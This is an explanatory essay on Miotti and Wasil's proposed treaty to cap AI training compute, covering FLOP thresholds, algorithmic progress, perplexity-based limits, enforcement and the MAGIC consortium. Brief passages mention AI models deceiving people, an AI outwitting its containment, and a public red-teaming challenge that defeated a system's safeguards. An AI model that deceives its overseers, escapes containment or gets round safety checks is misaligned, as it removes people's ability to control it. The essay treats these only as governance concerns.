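# Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty to cap the computing power used to train AI

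## Why a compute cap was proposed in 2023

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train one AI system. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would impose such a limit worldwide and commit states to negotiate an agency to enforce it. They gave their reasons in a companion paper, *Taking control*, published a day earlier, on 31 October 2023. They hoped to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence until someone could show how to control them. The draft treaty defines AGI as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence would exceed human performance in most or all domains, potentially including AI research.

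### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the model's output is nonsense. A computer then feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. After thousands or millions of these adjustments, the model can write, translate or program. The whole process is called a training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that large runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

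Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each of these steps is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of steps in its run. Engineers measure a chip's speed, by contrast, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the period, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips running for a week, or about 1,300 running for four weeks. A real run would need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

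A developer can calculate the total before training begins. For language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that companies do this calculation anyway, because a leading run can use tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. A regulator can apply a compute rule to a model that is still being planned, whereas testing what a model can do requires one that is at least partly trained.

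### Why compute looked like the easiest input to regulate

Developers need three technical inputs to make an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. The reason to limit compute is that more of it has so far tended to produce more capable models. Better algorithms have the same effect, though, and compute was chosen at least as much for practical reasons.

Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because anyone who obtains a copy can easily make another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them. Two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time, and the owner can always cut off a user. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of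 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers drawing over 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They concede that a state could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one does not reveal whether its chips are training an AI model.

Very few firms make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia, which designs data-center graphics chips, had over 90% of that market. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, and has become more so since the treaty was proposed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle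 held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Another reason to intervene at the training stage is that a finished model is hard to contain. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, and thieves or the developer can spread copies widely. Shavit likewise notes that once someone has trained a model illegally, others can copy it without detection. If the worry is that some models are too dangerous to exist at all, they must be stopped before or during training.

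It is less clear how well this argument supports the cap that Miotti and Wasil chose. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a low rental price. At the same rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around $700,000, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. The computation a dollar buys also doubles roughly every two years. The description of developers as a handful of giant firms fits the frontier much better, where the largest known run, by Epoch AI's count, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the largest known data center cost $35 billion. Few firms supply the chips at either scale, but enforcing a cap at 10^24 FLOP would mean monitoring many more developers than the phrase "a few companies" suggests.

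### The case against company scaling policies

By autumn 2023, warnings about AI had reached governments. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The UK then invited governments and companies to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and Miotti and Wasil wrote their proposal for that audience.

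Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI company under Connor Leahy, and at ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti now leads and that has since shifted to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The first version of *Taking control* lists Miotti and Wasil at ControlAI, with Conjecture as Miotti's second affiliation. The first version of the treaty lists Miotti at Conjecture and Wasil as an independent researcher. The versions posted in September 2025 name only Miotti.

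*Taking control* starts from the claim that extinction risk comes chiefly from "scaling", meaning building ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems. Most useful AI, such as software that detects cancer, does not need scaling. On this view, a compute cap would limit the dangerous activity while letting the rest of the field continue.

AI companies had their own proposal for managing the danger. Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models, promoted the same idea. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger precautions as those capabilities appear. The UK government had put "responsible capabilities scaling" on the summit's agenda.

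Miotti and Wasil object that companies' scaling policies put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Scaling continues unless auditors show that a model is dangerous, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor must show beforehand that it is safe. They also object that no one enforces the policies. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it may break its own policy if it believes that a less careful competitor is creating a greater risk. Companies need not specify what they will do when a test finds something alarming. Miotti and Wasil consider the tests unreliable too, because testers would need a complete list of dangerous capabilities and scenarios before a result could be reassuring, and nobody has such a list. They add that the safeguards do not exist, citing Anthropic's acknowledgment that it did not yet know what precautions its more advanced future systems would require.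 They conclude that governments must set the limit.

One of these charges is overstated, because Anthropic's policy did commit the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, though Anthropic itself would judge when that had happened. The best reply to the rest came from Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which then included ARC Evals. Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the policies make good regulation more likely, since they give critics something specific to attack and governments something to turn into law. Christiano agreed that even very good policies would leave a large risk, and that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce it further. But such a pause would have significant downsides and be politically difficult, and Christiano did not want it to be the only option.

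This reply answers the complaints about enforcement and vagueness fairly well, because a legislature could make the policies compulsory and precise. It is a much weaker answer to the complaints about missing safeguards and unreliable tests. A legal duty to apply safeguards achieves little if nobody knows how to build them. The case for a cap rather than stricter testing rules rests on the last two complaints, so anyone who expects tests and safeguards to improve quickly has less reason to accept it.

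*Taking control* contains three proposals:

- Governments would set up MAGIC, a multinational consortium that alone could do research above the cap, an idea from Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.
- They would prohibit everyone else from developing AI systems with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Below the cap but above a lower threshold, developers would have to give regulators positive evidence that a system is safe before building it.

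Applied literally, the third proposal would require a regulator to refuse every application for now. Miotti and Wasil suggest some evidence that a regulator might accept, for instance that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But they admit that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system is safe in this sense.

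### The timetable and what governments did instead

Miotti and Wasil wanted to act quickly because some experts expected highly dangerous systems within two to five years. Under their plan, one major country, preferably the US or the UK, would impose a national cap at once. It would also draft an international treaty and build a "kill switch", a tested procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Six months after the Bletchley summit, other countries would consider the treaty at a second summit, and after twelve months most of the major AI powers would have signed it.

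Miotti and Wasil cited polls as evidence of public support. In one American survey, 82% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. In a British survey that ControlAI commissioned, 78% favoured a "global watchdog". These results show support for slower development and for oversight in general, but neither measures support for a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute.

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (quoted in Chambers). *Taking control* had said beforehand that an adequate result would include recognition of the extinction risk and agreement in principle to limit scaling. The declaration fell short of that. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* gives developers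 a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans. A government statement to the UK Parliament listed among the results a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and a new AI Safety Institute to test models. It also mentioned that the government had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, the approach that Miotti and Wasil had just called inadequate.

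No national cap followed. President Biden had signed an executive order two days before the summit that set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company that crossed it only had to notify the government and report on its security and test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The second summit took place on schedule, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, but no treaty was up for negotiation. Ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the ministerial statement, ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. These would depend on what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon, rather than on how much compute went into it. China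 attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Companies separately made a voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks and to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks within their own thresholds, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. This promise was firmer than the policies of 2023 but still let each company choose its thresholds. Most AI powers were to have signed the proposed treaty by November 2024, but no negotiations on a compute cap had taken place by then.

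Miotti and Wasil had a proposed treaty ready for these meetings. It would require states to prohibit AI systems above one compute threshold, regulate those above a lower one, ban AGI and superintelligence outright, and negotiate the creation of an international agency for enforcement and research. They took some of its principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and a 2023 blueprint for a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

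## The two compute thresholds and whether they track danger

### What Articles I to III and XI require

Article II of Miotti and Wasil's treaty contains the main obligations. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, each state must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, whether civilian or military. Between that level and the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, states must regulate AI systems, and anyone who develops or uses one would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. This requirement is less strict than the one in the companion paper, *Taking control*, under which a developer must first give evidence that the system is safe, but it covers users as well as developers.

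Another clause bans human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, however little compute went into them. It is meant to catch dangerous systems trained with less compute than the cap, but the treaty gives no test for recognising them. In 2023, a government could have argued either way about whether GPT-4 met the treaty's definition of AGI. Nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training, so states could usually apply this ban only after someone had built a prohibited system, and would have to rely on the compute thresholds to prevent one from being built.

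Under Article III, states meet in Geneva a year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The article calls both thresholds imperfect proxies and predicts that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and new prompting techniques. It has no schedule or formula for lowering the limits. Article XI lets each state add stricter rules, based for example on test results, the number of parameters or particular dangerous capabilities.

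### The choice of 10^24

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT" and give several reasons for starting there. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would match the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought human-level AI could come within two or three years. Most AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP, so it could continue.

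These are reasons to want a low cap soon, but they would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP about as well. Moravec's forecast concerned processing speed, whereas the cap limits the total number of operations in a training run. GPT-4's exam results came from a model trained with roughly 20 times the compute the cap allows. Other proposals set different thresholds. One by Tolga Bilge, listed in the treaty review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would reserve all development above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory.

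The companion paper also swaps the consequences of setting the threshold too low and too high. A low threshold would delay safe development, and a high one could let someone develop AGI outside MAGIC, but the paper warns of AGI if the threshold is "too low" and of delays if it is "too high". This is surely a slip, since the rest of the argument makes sense only with the consequences switched back, but Miotti and Wasil repeat the "too low" error later.

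### How much hardware each threshold allows

Nvidia's H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a real training run it might achieve 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, which comes to 3.5 × 10^19 in a day. Reaching 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips running for a month. The Danger Threshold is a thousand times lower, so a university laboratory with a single server of eight H100s could reach it in less than four days.

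The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, arrives at a smaller figure. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that also prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, or about 11,700 chip-days, well under half of 29,000. They assume that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and runs the chips at 50% of their maximum speed. On the slower assumptions behind the 29,000 figure, the same 16 chips would need about five years. An inspector inferring from a chip count what someone could have trained would be wise to use MIRI's figure.

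The treaty's definition of FLOP causes a more serious problem. Article I defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Read literally, the treaty ignores nearly all the work in a modern training run. A more generous reading would convert shorter operations into 32-bit equivalents in proportion to their length, but a developer could then perform 2 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit or 4 × 10^24 in 8-bit without breaking the cap. A redraft could easily fix this, for example by using Scher and colleagues' rule, which counts either the total operations in whatever format the developer uses or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

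Governments have also set compute thresholds, but the main European and American ones are higher than the treaty's cap and don't prohibit training above them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in President Biden's revoked reporting rule.

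| Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | H100s needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP (treaty, Danger Threshold) | Regulation of developers and users | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP (treaty, Moratorium Threshold) | Ban | 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Extra duties for the provider | 10,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP (US order, revoked) | Notification and reporting | 100,000 |

A badly placed threshold does limited harm under the European or American rules, because the result is that some harmless models require paperwork and some risky ones don't. Under the treaty, the same error would either ban a useful product or permit a dangerous one, so a compute ban needs a much closer link between compute and danger than a reporting rule does.

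### Models the ban would have covered

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released eight months before Miotti and Wasil published the treaty. Because the ban covers possession and use, and Article II exempts no existing system, the treaty, read literally, would have required OpenAI to withdraw and delete GPT-4. *Taking control* refers only to prohibiting "development" above the cap, so Miotti and Wasil may have meant to stop new models and leave existing ones alone.

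A literal ban would now be more disruptive than it would have been then. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. The largest with a published estimate was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, or 460 times the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceed 10^24. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Some developers have also published their models for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Everyone who kept a copy would possess a prohibited system.

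Many models would also fall in the regulated band. Epoch AI found that almost half of the large models it tracked up to 2024 were available for download, and that most of these had used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Businesses and researchers that run such models on their own machines would have to show a regulator their safeguards.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

The treaty describes compute as a proxy for what a model can do. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended compute thresholds as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advised against using compute alone to decide what precautions a model requires. Sara Hooker was more sceptical, arguing in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Neither position supports an outright ban at a fixed number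 of operations.

Changes in how companies train models have since strengthened Hooker's objection. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly and teaches it to reason at length before answering. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%, although the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics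 competition, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

If a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and adds a tenth as much reasoning training, the total is 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is well within what the treaty allows, but the model may be far more capable than one would expect from a 10% increase in compute.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Compute rules usually count only the smaller model's training. The treaty's harshest provision helps here, because a ban on possessing any model above 10^24 FLOP also prevents anyone from distilling one.

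A limit on training compute does not cover the compute used to run a model. Users can improve a reasoning model's performance without further training by letting it work on a problem for longer or connecting it to a web browser and programming tools. Article I includes the compute used to run a model in its definition of compute, but Article II counts only the compute required to develop a system. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws built around pre-training were losing their basis as companies turned to such methods. Caputo also suggested that pre-training might be hitting a wall, but later evidence points the other way. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training and found that they had improved about seven times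 faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

A compute limit still has advantages. Epoch AI and its co-writers point out that auditors can check how much compute a training run used after it ends, and that the figure is comparable across companies. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most. Reasoning training works best on a strong base model, so a limit on pre-training indirectly limits what post-training can achieve. A global cap at 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly slow AI down, but it could not hold capability at a known level.

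### What algorithmic progress does to a fixed cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. To keep capability constant for three years, states would have to divide the cap by 27 (3 × 3 × 3), to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. About 36 H100s can perform that many operations in a month, compared with the 1,000 needed to reach the original cap.

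The Moratorium Threshold starts 1,000 times higher than the Danger Threshold. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach the Danger Threshold's starting level of 10^21 FLOP after about 6.3 years, leaving no regulated band between them unless states had lowered the Danger Threshold as well. If they had lowered both at the same rate, regulation would by then begin at 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about 42 minutes.

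Progress may be faster than this. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* mentions newer data on which the trend "appears to be much faster", but gives no figure. If progress were tenfold a year, for instance, the cap would have to fall 1,000-fold in three years rather than 6.3. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A yearly conference in Geneva could easily respond too late to a jump like that.

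A fixed compute threshold can permit much more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, yet DeepSeek trained it with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. That is only about three times a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Lowering the cap can outlaw existing models, because the treaty bans possession and use as well as training. If states cut the limit threefold each year, GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, would become illegal in the second year, while newer models with the same abilities but less training compute would stay legal. States could avoid this by applying each new limit only to later training runs, but Articles II and III make no such distinction.

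### MIRI's case for the same number

MIRI responds to the complaint that compute is a poor proxy by arguing that the alternatives come too late. It would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but by the time developers can test a model's capabilities, they may be unable to contain it.

MIRI then argues for a wide margin. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Formulas called scaling laws predict how much better a model will get at predicting text as its compute increases, but they assume fixed algorithms and data, and better text prediction does not correspond closely to particular dangerous abilities. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. It therefore sets its limit well below the compute used to train the largest existing models, which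 it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense, and allows for a year or two of algorithmic progress before an agreement takes effect.

This is a better defence of a low cap than the one in *Taking control*, because it does not depend on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It still does not justify 10^24 FLOP in particular, and MIRI says it is not tied to that number. The agreement between the two proposals does not independently confirm the number either. At threefold progress a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 permits what would have taken about 9 × 10^24 two years earlier, so MIRI's limit is considerably looser than Miotti and Wasil's was when they proposed it.

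The larger difference is that MIRI's agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Developers using more than 10^22 FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is unavoidable because continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Miotti and Wasil define "algorithmic improvement" in Article I, but no article of their treaty restricts it. If the threefold trend is even roughly right, their cap can only delay dangerous systems for some years. States could extend the delay by repeatedly lowering the cap, but only until enforcement became impractical.

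MIRI also exempts existing models, since nobody can recall those that developers have published. People could keep using them and retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP. That limit would have blocked R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. But the exemption leaves very strong base models in circulation, and a more efficient method of post-training might fit within the limit. Read literally, Miotti and Wasil's treaty closes this gap, but it also outlaws products that millions of people use.

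### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing limits on a model's perplexity instead of its training compute (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. AI companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Better algorithms lower perplexity even when compute stays the same, so such a limit would not go out of date the way a FLOP cap does.

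Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but pointed out that perplexity does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit on pre-training would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. As an example of how much reinforcement learning can add, Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, had about the same pre-training result but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models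 available for download, those with equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still support the idea, but they warn that companies could game the measure. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They also want limits on algorithmic research. Otherwise companies would accumulate better methods they were not yet allowed to use, and could advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They conclude, much as MIRI did about compute, that a limit on perplexity will not last without limits on the research that gets around it.

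## How the treaty would be enforced and whether states would join

### What each state would have to do

Miotti and Wasil's treaty leaves enforcement to each state until an international agency exists. Article V requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". Advanced hardware means chips that developers could use to build a system above the Danger Threshold, a definition that covers almost any modern AI chip. The treaty does not name the authorities. It also does not define "large concentrations", so a government could report only its ten biggest data centers and argue that it had complied.

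Under Article V, this self-reporting is also meant to help inspectors detect secret facilities. A list of declared sites can help with this only if inspectors may also search other places, and the treaty does not yet give anyone that right.

Article IV requires each state to prepare and regularly test a kill switch of the kind that Miotti and Wasil describe in *Taking control*. Developers using more than a certain amount of compute would register with the government, and a small team of officials would monitor the risks and have a direct line to the companies. Every few months the officials would hold a drill. For example, they might imagine that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users commit highly dangerous cyberattacks, and work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills would be useful even without a cap because they would show how long a shutdown takes. But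 they depend on a cooperative company that runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so they would not work for downloadable models.

Article VIII sets up a hotline between national leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers, who would have to report dangerous projects and suspected violations. States must also give "appropriate protections" to whistleblowers, defined as people who report to the state where the activity takes place or to a trusted international agency. Until such an agency exists, an engineer on a secret government project would have to report to the government running the project to be protected. Scher and colleagues handle this better in MIRI's draft agreement, which bans retaliation, cancels non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

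Finally, Article II requires states to investigate credible threats and report anyone they suspect of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but the US, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. Since the US and China lead the world in AI, this procedure is weakest against the two states most able to break the cap. It could work against a smaller country, though North Korea kept its weapons programme after the Council imposed sanctions over its 2006 nuclear test.

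### What the treaty leaves to later negotiation

Article V commits states to negotiate in good faith on a protocol for independent inspections, and Article VI commits them to negotiate on the agency, but neither sets a deadline. Article IX commits states to talks on ending the AI arms race, in wording close to a clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That clause has required the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament since 1970, but they still have nuclear weapons. Article VII, on sharing the benefits of safe AI, is a single sentence.

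The treaty also contains no sanctions. Under Article XII, two states that disagree about whether one of them has broken the treaty must negotiate or settle the matter by other peaceful means. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by allowing its governing bodies to recommend collective measures against a violator and refer the case to the UN.

States often agree on principles first and details later, as they did on climate change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews work by two legal scholars, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour this approach for AI. But they advise negotiators to list the later agreements in advance, with a timetable, and to specify from the start how states will verify compliance. Miotti and Wasil's treaty does neither. Its ban would apply at once, while inspections would come later, if at all, so a state would have to give up its most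 advanced systems before it could check that its rivals had done the same.

### MAGIC and its exemption from the cap

*Taking control* describes the agency in more detail. MAGIC, the consortium exempt from the cap, would be the world's only AGI project. Scientists from all the member states would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. MAGIC would also set the thresholds, certify national regulators, maintain the kill switch and study how to control powerful AI.

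The treaty does not exempt its new agency from the cap. Article II requires states to prohibit every AI system above the cap, yet Article VI gives the agency the job of researching "highly powerful" AI. Even if the ban does not bind the agency itself, which is not a state, the country hosting it would have to prohibit any work there on systems above the cap. Read literally, the treaty would let the agency study only models below the cap. This may be an oversight, but negotiators would have to settle it before anything else about the agency.

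The forum commenter was relieved that the treaty left out the exemption, arguing that an international consortium would know no better than a company how to control AI beyond the cap. Secure buildings keep thieves out but may not contain an AI cleverer than its guards. The commenter also doubted that an exemption could win political support, because people might accept a limit with no exceptions, but governments would resist one that let somebody else build what they could not.

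An argument for allowing a single joint project is that someone has to learn how to control more powerful systems, and part of that research may require having one to study. A project with no competitors could stop whenever its results looked alarming, which companies in a race find hard to do. Treaty members would also share in the research, which would give states a reason to join.

These are good arguments for letting a consortium exceed the cap somewhat, but they do not justify letting it train without any limit. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty also has a joint laboratory, but it bans everyone, including the laboratory, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. MAGIC has no such ceiling. Scher and colleagues would instead let a technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, unless the US or China objected.

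### Who could lift the cap

Under Article VI, the agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty does not define "compelling", and states would have no vote. The agency would be judging its own work, and its scientists might well want to continue. Even a correct judgment would be a poor reason to lift the cap for everyone, because evidence that a secure international laboratory can build superintelligence safely does not show that a company can. Under the stricter proposal in *Taking control*, both world leaders and MAGIC's researchers would have to be convinced, and only MAGIC would then go ahead.

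Lifting the cap could also cause a sudden jump in capability. The largest known training run used about 500 times the compute that the treaty allows. If states kept their data centers and later removed the cap in one step, the next generation of models could use 500 times as much compute as the last, along with any better algorithms that researchers had since found. Training compute at the frontier has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, which gives people some time to notice problems. The agency could avoid the jump by raising the cap in stages, since Article VI also lets it adjust the threshold, but it isn't required to.

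*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such agreements should end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies what must be true of the world before its limits expire. Most deal only with a state that wants to leave early. A fixed end date is simple, but companies could prepare for it and expand as soon as it arrived. If the limits instead ended after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits would be tempted to cause an accident.

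Finke thinks that progress in safety research and in society's readiness would track the danger best, but finds this progress hard to turn into a test. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit in stages, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If states could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This is a better procedure than Article VI's, because states rather than the agency make the final decision. Its weakness is that a state that wanted the limit gone could reject both the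 conditions and the extension, whereas Miotti and Wasil's cap stays in place until someone acts to remove it.

### Whether inspectors could detect violations

Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 H100s is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. About 1,000 H100s can reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so a cluster large enough to break the cap in that time might go undetected.

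Their own agreement tries to solve this by registering chips. Within 120 days, states would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. They would submit a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. A facility would have to shut down if monitors could not verify what its chips were doing.

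Some chips would probably escape the register. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His testimony suggests that sales records alone would not give inspectors a complete count, though it does not show how many chips are missing. Under a worldwide agreement, more countries would look for smuggled chips than under American export controls, but any state or company that wanted to evade the cap would also have a stronger reason to hide them.

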